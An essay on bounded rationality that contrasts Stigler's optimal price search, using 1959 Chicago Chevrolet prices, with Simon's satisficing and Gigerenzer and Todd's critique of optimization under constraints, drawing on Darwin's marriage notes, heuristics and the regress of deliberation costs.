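# Gigerenzer's objection to bounded rationality as optimization under constraints

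## How a car buyer stops searching, according to Stigler and Simon

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, used the term "bounded rationality" for decision making by agents with limited knowledge, time and computing power. Scholars still dispute what the term should cover. Many economists read it as optimization under constraints, which means choosing the best amount of search or thought, given the time, effort and money it takes. In 1999 two psychologists, Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, objected that finding this best amount can take more knowledge and computation than the unlimited rationality this approach was meant to replace. Buying a car illustrates the disagreement.

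The idea of unbounded rationality comes from expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how much a decision maker values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. An unboundedly rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, with no limit on time, knowledge or computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes such an agent as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimization problem. A car buyer like that would already know every dealer's price and would drive straight to the cheapest. Actual buyers have to visit a dealer to learn its price, and each trip takes part of a day, so they need a stopping rule, a rule for when to end a search and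 decide.

### Planning the number of visits

The Chicago economist George Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, started from the fact that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. His examples included the prices of an identical Chevrolet at 27 Chicago dealers in February 1959. After an average amount of haggling, the prices ranged from $2,350 to $2,515, with a mean of $2,436 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around a mean) of $42.

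A buyer who visits more dealers can expect a lower price, but each visit saves less than the one before. Stigler illustrated this with a market in which half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. One quotation gives an expected price of $2.50. With two, the buyer misses the low price only if both sellers ask $3, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected price falls to $2.25. A third quotation lowers it by another 12.5 cents, and a fourth by about 6 cents. The cost of a visit stays roughly constant because it is mostly the buyer's time. Stigler's rule is to keep searching until the expected saving from one more quotation equals its cost.

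For prices that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Stigler listed how far the lowest of several quotations should fall below the mean: 0.564 standard deviations with two quotations, 0.846 with three, 1.029 with four, 1.163 with five, and 1.267 with six. He did not apply the list to the Chevrolets, but we can do so by multiplying each figure by $42, the standard deviation of their prices. Suppose a visit costs the buyer $5.

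| Dealers visited | Expected lowest price | Saving from the last visit | Price plus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,436.00 | – | $2,441.00 |
| 2 | $2,412.31 | $23.69 | $2,422.31 |
| 3 | $2,400.47 | $11.84 | $2,415.47 |
| 4 | $2,392.78 | $7.69 | $2,412.78 |
| 5 | $2,387.15 | $5.63 | $2,412.15 |
| 6 | $2,382.79 | $4.37 | $2,412.79 |

The fifth dealer is worth about $5.60 and the sixth about $4.40, so the buyer plans five visits and then buys from the cheapest of the five. This example assumes that asking prices follow a bell curve, though Stigler suspected that they usually trail off further on the high side. The last column shows that making four or six visits would cost the buyer only about 64 cents more than making five. Buying from the first dealer would cost $29 more than the five-visit plan.

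### Accepting or refusing each price

A buyer who has planned five visits makes all five, even if the first dealer asks $2,350 and another visit would then save about 30 cents on average. Later economists therefore let the buyer decide after each quotation whether to keep searching. In the standard version, which Harstad and Postlewaite (1979) summarize in *Expected Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning*, the buyer pays a fixed cost for each quotation, knows the probability distribution of prices, and wants the lowest expected total of price and search costs. The best strategy is to set a reservation price, R, and buy as soon as a dealer asks R or less.

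To find R, imagine a buyer who already holds an offer at exactly that price. One more visit costs c and produces a new price, p. If p is lower than R she saves R − p, and if it is higher she saves nothing. R is the price at which the cost and the average saving balance:

c = E[max(R − p, 0)]

where E stands for the expected value. With any offer above R, another visit is worth its cost. With any offer below R, it isn't.

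The formula has a simple solution when prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that the next price is below R is then R, and the average saving when it is below R is R/2, so the expected saving is R²/2. Setting this equal to c gives R = √(2c). If a visit costs 0.02, then R is 0.2. One seller in five charges less than this, so the buyer makes five visits on average, at a total cost of 0.1, and pays an average price of 0.1. Her expected total is 0.2, which equals R. The textbook section *13.5 Search* explains that the best reservation price always equals the expected total cost of buying.

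For the Chevrolets, with the same bell curve and the same $5 a visit, R comes to about $2,402. Roughly one dealer in five would ask less than that. The buyer makes a little under five visits on average, much as before, but her expected total cost is $10 lower than under the fixed plan, because she stops when luck lets her. (Planning ahead can still be better when answers are slow. Burdett and Judd (1983), in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, give the case of a consumer who collects prices by letter and must buy within two weeks, and who does better to send several letters at once.)

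The rule is easy to follow once the buyer knows R, because at each dealer she only has to compare the asking price with R. To calculate R, she needs the price distribution, because the formula averages over all the prices that might come next. If she is wrong about the distribution, she may set R too low or too high. A buyer who knows the mean price but believes that the standard deviation is $84, twice its real size, will calculate a reservation price of about $2,338. None of the 27 dealers asked so little, so if she held to that number she would visit all of them and go home without a car. If she believes that the standard deviation is $21, half its real size, she will accept any price up to about $2,428.

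Stigler acknowledged that a buyer in a wholly new market doesn't know how widely prices vary and so has "no idea of the rational amount of search he should make". Such a buyer would presumably estimate the spread while searching, but Stigler left the problems this raises "for others to explore". He thought the case was unusual, since people generally come to a market with some notion of how much prices differ. The spread depends on how much other buyers search, which depends on the kind of good. For instance, people search more for things that take a large share of their spending. This is a fair point about groceries, or about a car dealer's regular customers. It lets someone buying her first car guess that prices won't be wildly different, but that guess is much less precise than a standard deviation of $42.

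The economist Michael Rothschild took up the problem that Stigler had left in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (1974). He studied a buyer who begins with beliefs about which distributions are possible and revises them by the rules of probability after every quotation. Such a buyer may not have a single threshold price. In an example of his that Harstad and Postlewaite retell, a price can be 1, 2 or 3, and a quotation costs 0.01. The buyer thinks that either every seller asks 3, or 99 percent of sellers ask 1 and the rest ask 2. She buys if the first seller asks 3, because she concludes that everyone does, but keeps looking if the first seller asks 2, because she concludes that almost everyone else asks 1.

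Rothschild proved that for one well-behaved family of starting beliefs this cannot happen to a buyer who minimizes expected cost. She has a threshold price, but it depends on the prices she has already seen. Harstad and Postlewaite then showed that the odd pattern can return, with the same family of beliefs, when the buyer maximizes expected utility and can choose how much to buy. A buyer who doesn't know the price distribution therefore has more to work out than one who does, and Gigerenzer and Todd would object to this kind of requirement. Much of the later literature assumes that she knows the distribution. Burdett and Judd say in a footnote that they assume their agents "know a great deal" and do not discuss how the agents came to know it.

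### Taking the first price under $2,400

Simon's buyer can start without any of this. She settles on a price that would be good enough, say $2,400, and buys from the first dealer who asks less. Four of the 27 Chicago dealers asked less than that. If she visits dealers in random order, she will need between five and six visits on average, but there is a 42 percent chance that the first five dealers will all ask $2,400 or more.

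Simon described this way of choosing in 1955 and named it satisficing in 1956. To satisfice is to take the first option that meets an aspiration level, the standard for counting as good enough. Simon's example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* is the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. One objection is that a sensible person prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers can arrive one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

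Simon borrowed the idea of an aspiration level, such as the buyer's $2,400, from psychologists, including Kurt Lewin, who had found that people's aspirations follow their experience. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon said that aspirations rise in surroundings that offer many good alternatives and fall in harsher ones. A car buyer might start with the price her brother paid last year. If the first dealer asks $2,360, she will aim for a lower price the next time she buys a car. If eight dealers in a row ask more than $2,400, she may decide that $2,425 will do. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reduces the procedure to three steps: set an aspiration level, search until an option meets it, and if none does within a fixed period, change the level by a certain amount and search again.

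A buyer who finds no acceptable car can lower the standard or, as Simon noted in 1955, look for new alternatives, which might mean visiting dealers in the next town. Simon thought that more persistent choosers would rely more on finding new alternatives. A buyer can also set separate aspirations for price, mileage and trunk size, and take the first car that meets all three, without deciding how many dollars a larger trunk is worth.

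There is good evidence that people in the car trade do something of this kind, though it comes from sellers rather than buyers. Artinger and colleagues report a study of online used-car pricing in which nearly all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Dealers with more competitors nearby waited less time between cuts. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot can therefore have different prices, because one has been there longer and has already been marked down. A conventional equilibrium model fitted the average price and the overall spread in this market, but the three-step procedure, unlike the model, predicted how dealers changed their prices over time.

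### The same threshold, set in two ways

One buyer calculated a reservation price of $2,402, and the other has an aspiration level of $2,400, so they will almost always accept and refuse the same cars. Artinger and colleagues report that people in experiments stop at the first option above some level. This result shows that people use thresholds, but not how they arrive at them.

The calculating buyer's reservation price depends on the cost of a visit and on the distribution of prices. If a visit costs $10 instead of $5, she recomputes and will accept about $2,420. A run of expensive dealers doesn't change her reservation price, because she knew the odds of such a run from the start. Simon's buyer becomes less demanding after such a run and may never put a figure on the cost of a visit. In principle an observer could use this difference to tell the two buyers apart, but a buyer of Rothschild's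 sort, who is still learning the distribution, may also become less demanding after a series of high prices.

Simon had derived a calculated threshold himself in the appendix to his 1955 paper, which works out the best acceptance price for the house seller on each day. This price equals the amount the seller can expect to receive if he refuses today's offers and sets his later acceptance prices optimally, so he can compute it by starting from the last possible day and working backward. Simon pointed out that this calculation requires "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers in every later period. He suggested that a seller without that information will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations".

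Simon saw Stigler's paper, which appeared six years later, as a step back. In his Nobel lecture, he said Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He conceded that aspirations that keep adapting might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search, and some economists go further and argue that satisficing is optimization under another name. Simon valued his procedure because a person could carry it out with the information and arithmetic ability they actually had.

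This procedure is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee a good aspiration level. A buyer who sets hers at $2,300 will waste visits until she raises it. One who sets it at $2,450 can buy from 15 of the 27 dealers and will usually be done in a visit or two. But if the prices lie around the middle of the $50 bands in which Stigler reported them, she will end up about $17 worse off, including search costs, than if she had held out for $2,400.

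## Darwin's marriage decision and the argument of Gigerenzer and Todd

Gigerenzer and Todd based their objection on Charles Darwin's decision about whether to marry, which was messier than comparing prices at car dealers because its consequences differed in kind. In 1838, the 29-year-old Darwin wrote "This is the Question" at the top of a scrap of paper and listed the consequences of marrying in one column and of not marrying in the other. Marriage would bring children, someone to take care of the house, and a constant companion ("better than a dog anyhow"). Staying single would leave him more money for books, the conversation of clever men at clubs, and no duty to visit relatives. Under the first column he wrote "Marry – Marry – Marry Q. E. D", and the following year he married his cousin Emma Wedgwood.

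Darwin didn't record how he got from the two lists to the conclusion. In *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, the opening chapter of their 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, Gigerenzer and Todd imagined four ways he could have done it, one for each of four "visions of rationality". They accept two of these, satisficing and fast-and-frugal heuristics, as bounded rationality. A fast-and-frugal heuristic is a simple rule for searching, stopping and deciding that uses little information and computation. They call the other two, unbounded rationality and optimization under constraints, "demons", in the old Greek sense of supernatural beings, because both assume powers of reasoning that no person has. Economists had introduced optimization under constraints to make their agents more human, so grouping it with unbounded rationality needs some defense.

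### Two imaginary Darwins

If Darwin had been unboundedly rational, he would have researched every possible consequence of marrying and of staying single, then chosen the option with the higher expected utility. Gigerenzer and Todd remark that this research could have taken years that he would otherwise have spent studying barnacles and writing the *Origin of Species*.

A Darwin who optimizes under constraints tries to save some of that time. He has listed two consequences of marriage, companionship and children, with their probabilities and utilities. Before he looks for a third, he calculates whether finding it would be worth the effort. Gigerenzer and Todd argue that this Darwin may do more work than the other. Their argument contains three independent claims.

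One claim is that Darwin can't value the next piece of information without the knowledge that the search was meant to supply. Suppose the two consequences he has considered so far put marriage ahead by 10 units of utility. A third is worth finding only if it might change his mind. Say he thinks it equally likely to move the balance by 20 or by 5 units toward marriage, or by 5 or by 20 units away from it. In the first three cases he marries anyway. In the fourth he stays single and avoids a loss of 10 units. The expected benefit of looking is therefore a quarter of 10, or 2.5 units, and he should look if the time and effort would lose him less than that. The arithmetic is easy once he has the four figures, but it is hard to see where he would get them.

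The car buyer can learn from experience what to expect from further search, because one dealer's price is a fair guide to what others might ask. The consequences missing from Darwin's list have little in common. One of his worries was that his wife might dislike London and he would have to leave. To estimate how much an unlisted consequence of this sort could matter, he more or less has to think of it first, by which point he has already done the searching. Gigerenzer and Todd conclude that he needs "the same kind of knowledge" as the unboundedly rational Darwin. That seems right about the kind of knowledge, but he may need much less of it. If the last few reasons he thought of barely moved him, he can guess that the next one won't either, without knowing what it is.

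Gigerenzer and Todd also claim that the calculation has to be repeated at every step. This could make the second Darwin slower than the unboundedly rational one. Suppose there are ten possible consequences. The unboundedly rational Darwin assesses each of them once. The second Darwin assesses all ten before he considers the first, the remaining nine before he considers the second, and the remaining eight before he decides to stop. He therefore makes 27 assessments to consider two consequences. He would have made ten if he had stopped before considering any, and 55 if he had gone through the whole list.

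The count depends on Darwin forgetting his earlier estimates. If he writes them down, he makes ten assessments once and only has to redo the averaging at each later step, so most of the excess disappears. The count also treats a rough guess about a consequence as equal in effort to a proper investigation of it. If a guess takes a tenth of the effort, 27 guesses and two investigations add up to 4.7 units of work, against ten for the unboundedly rational Darwin. The car buyer who knows the price distribution calculates her reservation price only once and uses it at every dealer.

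Gigerenzer and Todd's main statement allows for such cases, since they rightly wrote only that optimization under constraints "can require even more knowledge and computation than unbounded rationality". They were less careful a page later, when they ended their discussion of the constrained Darwin by writing that "even the unboundedly rational Darwin could make a decision faster than this".

Gigerenzer and Todd were partly referring to the opportunity cost of further thought. Darwin must compare the benefit of thinking longer with the value of whatever else he could do with the time, such as dissecting another barnacle. The car buyer was given a cost of $5 a visit, but Darwin would have to survey his other possible occupations and put a value on each, which is a second decision problem much like the first.

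Their remaining claim is that these calculations themselves take time. An agent who wants to make the best use of his time must therefore ask whether a calculation is worth making, but answering that question also takes time, so he must ask whether it is worth answering, and so on. Gigerenzer and Todd credit this regress problem to the economist John Conlisk and give it only a couple of sentences. It doesn't depend on the other two claims. Even if Darwin had perfect estimates and never forgot one, he would still face the regress unless he did the calculation without asking whether it was worth doing, and then he would no longer be optimizing all his use of time.

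### Sargent's remark about smarter economists

Gigerenzer and Todd found an apparent admission from the other side by the economist Thomas Sargent, who wrote in 1993 that when economists make the people in their models more "bounded", "we must be smarter, because our models become larger and more demanding". Gigerenzer quoted the remark in *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality* (2004) to show that optimization under constraints can be more demanding than full rationality "both mathematically and psychologically". But Sargent wrote "mathematically and econometrically", and his "we" refers to economists, whose workload he was describing.

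Under rational expectations, the standard assumption in macroeconomics, people already know the true probabilities in their economy. In *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, Sargent proposed to replace them with agents who "behave like econometricians" and estimate the probabilities from data. The economist then also has to decide what the agents know at the start and how they learn. Sargent's proposal has little to do with Stigler's question of when further search is no longer worthwhile, although Gigerenzer and Todd cite Sargent beside Stigler as a source for the stopping rule.

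QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, a lecture on Sargent's book, gives an example of how much the two workloads can differ. In a market model by Margaret Bray, people forecast the next price by averaging past prices with an initial belief, which anyone can do. An economist who observes only the prices and wants to recover the initial belief has a much harder task. In QuantEcon's simulations, the statistical penalty for assuming a badly wrong initial belief was about 5,230 with 5,000 observations and 5,279 with 50,000. For an ordinary parameter, ten times as much data would have made the penalty about ten times as large. Here the extra data added very little information about the initial belief because its influence had died out.

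A conclusion about the economist's work applies to the agent's only with the further premise that the agent has to solve the problem the economist writes down. Many economists deny this premise. Their models are as-if models, meant to predict behaviour and not to describe the process that produces it, so they can say that Darwin behaves as if he had weighed costs and benefits, whatever went on in his head. If an economist does mean the stopping calculation to describe thought, the story of the two Darwins already supplies the premise, and Sargent's remark adds nothing.

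### Simon's view of the optimizing reading

Simon agreed with Gigerenzer about what the term meant. He wrote in 1991 that "bounded rationality is not the study of optimization in relation to task environments". Gigerenzer and Todd report that he once said, with a mixture of humour and anger, that he had considered suing authors who used his concept to build ever more complicated and unrealistic models of decision making. The story depends on Gigerenzer's memory of a conversation, but it was published while Simon was alive, in a book he endorsed.

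Simon endorsed the book in an email of May 1999, which included a statement for the back cover. He wrote that the book "strikes a great blow for sanity in the approach to rationality" and showed why "more than minor tampering with existing optimization theory is called for". He added that Gigerenzer wouldn't believe he had skimmed the volume unless he found something to disagree with, and complained that it left out the difference between experts and novices.

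QuantEcon's *A Peculiar Definition of Bounded Rationality*, which comes from the economists' side, also reports that Simon read the manuscript of Sargent's book and wrote to him recommending that he not call his approach "bounded rationality". Simon found it preposterous to pretend that people act like econometricians. There is little doubt, then, that the economists were not using his term as he intended, though their models may still be good.

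### Gigerenzer's case since 2004

In his 2004 essay Gigerenzer gave four further reasons for doubting optimization, and most of them apply to both of the demons.

Some problems are intractable, meaning that no person or machine can compute the best answer in a reasonable time. Gigerenzer's examples are chess and probability calculations with many variables that depend on one another. Darwin's problem can grow in the same way if the value of each consequence depends on which others occur, as the value of money for books might depend on the number of children. He then has to evaluate combinations of consequences. Ten consequences that may or may not happen give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. An economist can simplify the problem until it has a computable optimum, but Gigerenzer compares that to giving up the study of chess for tic-tac-toe.

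For unfamiliar problems, Gigerenzer follows the economist Reinhard Selten, who pointed out that a person who doesn't know a method for solving a problem has to find one first, and may then need a method for finding methods. Gigerenzer concedes that nobody had put this argument into mathematical form. The argument applies better to Darwin, who was choosing for the first time, than to a dealer who prices cars every day.

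A decision maker can also optimize perfectly within a mistaken model. The car buyer did her arithmetic correctly but went home without a car because she had overestimated the spread of prices.

Gigerenzer aimed his last point at the as-if defence, which the economist Milton Friedman made famous in 1953. Friedman held that a theory should be judged by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. Gigerenzer replied that economists often test a model by how well it fits data they already have, whereas Friedman's test requires predicting new observations. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data, and every constraint a modeller adds to an optimization model brings more of them. This seems to me the most useful of the four points, because it replaces a dispute about realism with a test that both sides can run and that heuristics could also fail.

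By 2024, Gigerenzer was putting more weight on uncertainty than on the effort of calculating. In *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), he borrows the idea of a "small world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a lottery or a roulette table, the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence of every action. He argues that expected utility theory belongs in small worlds, as does Bayes' rule when the world is stable enough for the past to be a guide. In a large world, nobody can list everything that might happen, so there is no complete set of outcomes to assign probabilities to. Darwin's decision about marriage was plainly a large-world one. The price of a Chevrolet in Chicago in 1959 comes fairly close to a small world, which may be why Stigler's method looks so much better there.

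Gigerenzer has not softened his tone about the term "bounded rationality". He writes in the abstract of *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2024) that economists "hijacked" it. He now calls his own programme the study of ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and the environment in which it is used. Simon had illustrated the idea in 1956 with two imaginary animals. One lives where food is scattered at random and does well by running around until it bumps into some. The other lives where food is hidden in patches that it can find from cues, so it benefits from being able to learn and remember.

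### Three questions about a heart attack

A fast-and-frugal heuristic combines a search rule for where to look next, a stopping rule for when to end the search, and a decision rule for what to choose. In Take The Best, for example, a person comparing two options looks at cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable. She stops at the first cue on which the options differ and chooses the option it favours. She never estimates what another cue would be worth.

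Gigerenzer and Todd suggest that Darwin may have decided for one reason, the wish for a constant companion, because just before his "Q. E. D" he pictured himself alone all day in a "smoky dirty London house". If so, he didn't need to work out how many conversations with clever friends equal one child. But the notes are weak evidence for this. Darwin filled two columns of reasons before he decided, so even if one reason settled the matter, he didn't stop searching when he found it.

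Their medical example is more concrete. At a hospital in San Diego, staff recorded as many as 19 measurements for each patient admitted with a heart attack. The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed a decision tree that sorts the patients into high and low risk with at most three questions, which Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, set out as follows:

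1. Is the lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours above 91? If not, the patient is at high risk.
2. If it is, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the risk is low.
3. If so, is there sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat? If there is, the risk is high, and otherwise it is low.

The tree classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that used more of the measurements. Gigerenzer and Todd present it as help for a doctor who must decide quickly, but the first question can't always be answered quickly. One low reading settles it at once, while a patient whose pressure stays up can't pass it until a day has gone by. Todd and Gigerenzer also concede that building a decision tree can take a lot of computation, even if using one doesn't. Breiman's team had already done that computation, so the doctor doesn't have to.

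Broader tests support the same conclusion. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, describe a comparison on 20 real-world data sets between one-reason heuristics and standard methods such as multiple regression, which weighs and adds all the cues. The heuristics used about a third as many cues on average. They were nearly as accurate as the standard methods, and more accurate at predicting new data. A method that fits every cue also fits accidents in the data, which don't recur in new data.

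How well a simple heuristic works also depends on the structure of the environment. If four yes-or-no cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other three together, so a person who decides on the first alone loses nothing by ignoring the rest. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 3, the other cues can together outweigh the first, and she could easily make the wrong choice. Gigerenzer says that he and his colleagues have since found data sets on which simple heuristics match or beat machine-learning methods such as random forests. These results show that such environments exist but are little evidence of how common they are.

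### Looking at a dozen candidates

Once Darwin had decided to marry, he still had to find a wife, which meant searching among people instead of reasons. Mathematicians study a stylized version of this search called the secretary problem. An employer sees applicants one at a time in random order, knows nothing about the distribution of their quality, and can't return to anyone she has passed over. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, she should reject the first 37 percent and then take the first one who is better than all of those. With this rule, she hires the best applicant 37 percent of the time and sees 74 percent of the applicants on average.

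Few people need the single best applicant. Todd and Gigerenzer report simulations by Todd and Geoffrey Miller, who varied what counted as success and how many applicants the searcher let pass before setting an aspiration level. When the goal was to find someone in the top 10 percent of 100 to 1,000 applicants, the searcher needed to look at only a dozen before taking the next one who was better than all of them. This succeeded over 80 percent of the time, close to the maximum for rules of this type.

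With 100 applicants, the searcher who tries a dozen sees about 38 on average, roughly half as many as under the 37 percent rule. Her chance of getting the very best applicant is lower, about 26 percent instead of 37, but she is more likely to end up with somebody good. Under the 37 percent rule, there is a 37 percent chance that the best applicant is among those she lets go at the start. Nobody later can then beat the standard, so she is left with whoever comes last.

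Some evidence suggests that people search in this way. Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport gave 25 participants sequences of 80 values and compared their choices with three simple rules. A cut-off rule, which passes over a fixed number of values and then takes the next one that is the best so far, described 21 of the participants at least as well as the other two rules. It accounted for between 41 and 74 percent of their decisions. The researchers could choose the cut-off that suited each participant, so the result shows how well the rule can be fitted to people's choices, and Gigerenzer's warning about fit applies to it.

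The dozen rule requires no probabilities and no estimate of another candidate's worth, though it took simulations to find that twelve was a good number. The rule also depends on candidates arriving in random order. In a breeding season the most attractive mates pair off first, so the quality of the rest keeps falling. An animal using the rule would pass over a dozen and then wait for one better than all of them, which it would probably never meet.

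## A bet on a hard calculation and the economists' replies

Darwin and the car buyer both lacked facts about the world. The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagined a choice in which no such fact is missing. An agent can take $100, or she can take a sum that depends on a given 500-digit number: nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has the number in front of her and knows what a prime is. Her information settles which option is better, but she would need a long calculation to find out. (A computer can now do it in seconds, so suppose she has only pencil and paper.)

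Leonard Savage had raised the same difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires the bettor to compute the digit, because it assumes that people act on everything that follows logically from what they know. Savage thought this wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Lipman allowed for it by treating the agent as uncertain about logic. She gives some probability to the number being prime and some to its not being prime, though one of these is impossible, and she finds out which by calculating.

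### Adding the cost of thought

Suppose she thinks there is a one-half chance that the number is prime. Both options are then worth $100 on average. If she knew the answer, she would collect $200 half the time and $100 the other half, an average of $150, so the calculation is worth up to $50 to her. A 500-digit number picked at random would have about a one in 1,150 chance of being prime, so somebody must have picked this one to make the bet hard.

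John Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) introduced a notation for the regress that arises when calculation has a cost. P is the original problem, with thinking treated as free, and F(P) is the problem that also counts the cost of solving P. Solving F(P) takes thought too, so F(F(P)), or F²(P), adds that cost, and so on.

Suppose the calculation will take either $20 or $80 worth of her time, with equal chances. The average is $50, exactly what the answer is worth, so she can't tell whether to begin. If she first found out which it was, she could calculate only if it took $20 worth, and that would be worth up to $15. Finding out may itself cost either $5 or $25, and settling that question first would be worth up to $5. The possible gain can't rise from one level to the next, because learning whether a step is worth taking never gains her more than the step would if it were free. The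 time spent thinking needn't fall along with the gain, so at some level further thought is no longer worthwhile. She can't work out which level that is without more thought.

Conlisk conceded that the regress "seems to block any effort to maintain optimization as the ultimate logical basis" of models of behaviour. At some point the agent has to rely on something else, such as habit, learning or intuition. He advised modelling P and F(P) and stopping there, because he found F²(P) overly convoluted. The shrinking stakes give this advice some support.

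In Conlisk's version of F(P), the agent chooses an amount of deliberation, T, to maximize

E[Π(X(T))] − C·T

where X(T) is the decision she reaches after that much deliberation, Π is its payoff and C is the cost of a unit of deliberation. Suppose a shopkeeper's usual price earns her $64 less than the perfect price would, each hour of thought halves the expected loss, and an hour costs her $10. The first hour saves $32, the second $16 and the third $8, so she should stop after two. This is Stigler's rule with hours in place of dealers. It also shares the weakness that Gigerenzer and Todd saw in Darwin's case: to know what an hour will save, she needs some idea of how far she is from a price she hasn't found. Conlisk said that such a formula need not resemble thinking, just as an economist's production function doesn't look much like a factory floor.

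### Acting as if they had calculated

That is a form of Milton Friedman's as-if defence. If people only behave as if they had solved F(P), nobody has to solve it and there is no regress. Friedman and Savage's example was an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the laws of physics.

Conlisk answered that the defence holds only where people do behave as if they had optimized. He asked about a beginner at billiards taking a first shot, in poor light, on a warped and moving table, while friends and relatives guide the cue. People learn to act as if they had optimized when they face the same problem often and quickly see the results. A used-car dealer is in that position, but a young person planning a lifetime's saving gets no practice. Lipman's agent gets none either, since she learns almost nothing about the next number from finding out whether one is prime.

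Some economists add that competition removes anyone who fails to optimize. Conlisk replied that when thinking is costly, a firm with a cheap rule of thumb may outlast one that pays for perfect decisions. Competition also doesn't remove consumers who shop badly, though they live a little worse.

He also doubted that optimization deserves the credit for the predictions economists make with it. The economist Michael Grossman used utility maximization to explain how people's health varies with their economic circumstances, but noted that variants of his model "can be used to rationalize any observed correlation between two variables". This is Gigerenzer's complaint about fitting again. Gigerenzer (2016), in *Towards a Rational Theory of Heuristics*, thinks a theory of bounded rationality should not only predict well but also describe how people and institutions actually decide. An economist who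 only wants to forecast car sales can reasonably leave that out, but then has to show that the forecasts are good.

### Satisficing as optimal search

Another reply is that Simon's alternative is itself a form of optimization. In 1964 William Baumol and Richard Quandt described an "optimally imperfect decision", in which a person refines her calculations until the marginal cost of doing so equals the expected marginal gain. On this view, taking the first car under $2,400 may be the optimal policy for someone who finds thinking laborious. Jonathan Bendor, who rejects this argument, calls it the "hallway syllogism", a name Callebaut (2007) repeats in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*. The argument is that bounded rationality amounts to satisficing, satisficing is search that takes account of computation costs, and bounded rationality is therefore a minor tweak to optimal search theory.

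The economist Sidney Winter had already answered in 1964 that this was "merely to push the crucial problem back a stage". A buyer who satisfices optimally has to learn the relevant probabilities, recognize what type of search problem she faces and work out the right procedure for it, all with the limited abilities that made her satisfice. Radner, in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, instead groups the cost of computation with the costs of observation and communication, and thinks that all three require only an extension of Savage's framework. Savage had been less sure, because he worried about paradox.

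Conlisk considered whether people could learn the right amount of thought from experience, and found the conditions for this "delicate". People would have to face a long series of problems that stayed hard and all had the same best amount of deliberation, and they would have to find that amount.

The reduction is also too easy to defend, because an economist who infers the cost of a visit from the Chevrolet buyer's aspiration level can make nearly any level optimal. Her best aspiration level rises with that cost, so the claim has content only if someone measures the cost separately, or changes it and predicts which way her aspiration level will move.

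In his Nobel lecture, Simon reversed the reduction, saying that people can satisfice either by finding the best solution for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. By that account, Stigler's buyer is also a satisficer, because she finds the best solution for a simplified world in which prices follow a bell curve.

### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman analyzed the regress itself. He started with the agent's basic options, here the $100 and the gamble, and added every procedure she could use to reduce her uncertainty about them, such as trying a calculator. She may be unsure whether her calculator can handle the number, so he added ways of choosing among procedures, such as buying a book of algorithms, and so on. He asked whether the list is ever complete, meaning that it already contains every way of reducing her uncertainty about everything on it. Such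 a list is a fixed point, because repeating the process adds nothing to it.

Levels one, two, three and so on are not enough in general, even if the sequence never ends. A procedure could start with a calculation from the first level, then use one from the second, then one from the third, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, so combining all the finite levels still leaves it out. Lipman therefore continued the sequence with transfinite ordinals, which number the steps that come after an infinite series of steps.

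He showed that the longer sequence ends by counting branches. A procedure branches like a tree, because each result of a calculation can lead to a different next calculation, and the number of branches has an upper limit. Some level is so high that no procedure within this limit can draw on levels all the way up to it, so anything one might add there is already on the list. The proof requires that no single calculation resolve too many of the agent's uncertainties. With tighter limits on the length of procedures and on what each calculation can reveal, the ordinary infinite sequence is enough.

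The economist constructs this hierarchy to describe all the agent's options, and the agent doesn't have to reason through it herself. The economist then assumes that she takes the option that seems best to her. Lipman saw no alternative to this assumption, because a person who thinks one option is best would hardly choose another. He concluded that economists can consistently assume that an agent has limited rationality and also optimizes.

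This makes the economist's model consistent, but "optimal" now means very little. Somebody who takes the $100 because long numbers frighten her is optimizing in Lipman's sense. So is Simon's buyer, if stopping at $2,400 seems best to her. Lipman also pointed out that his proof is nonconstructive. It shows that a complete list exists but not how to build one, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given. Gigerenzer and Todd had asked how a person could calculate when to stop searching, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

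### Judging the act apart from the deliberation

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, argues that the problems in such a hierarchy look less and less like those people face. The effort needed to solve them rises quickly with each level, while the benefit soon dwindles. Jon Elster had proposed that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and act by satisficing. Thorstad objects that she can still deliberate about what aspiration level to set, in what order to look at the options and when to lower her standard, so the regress continues.

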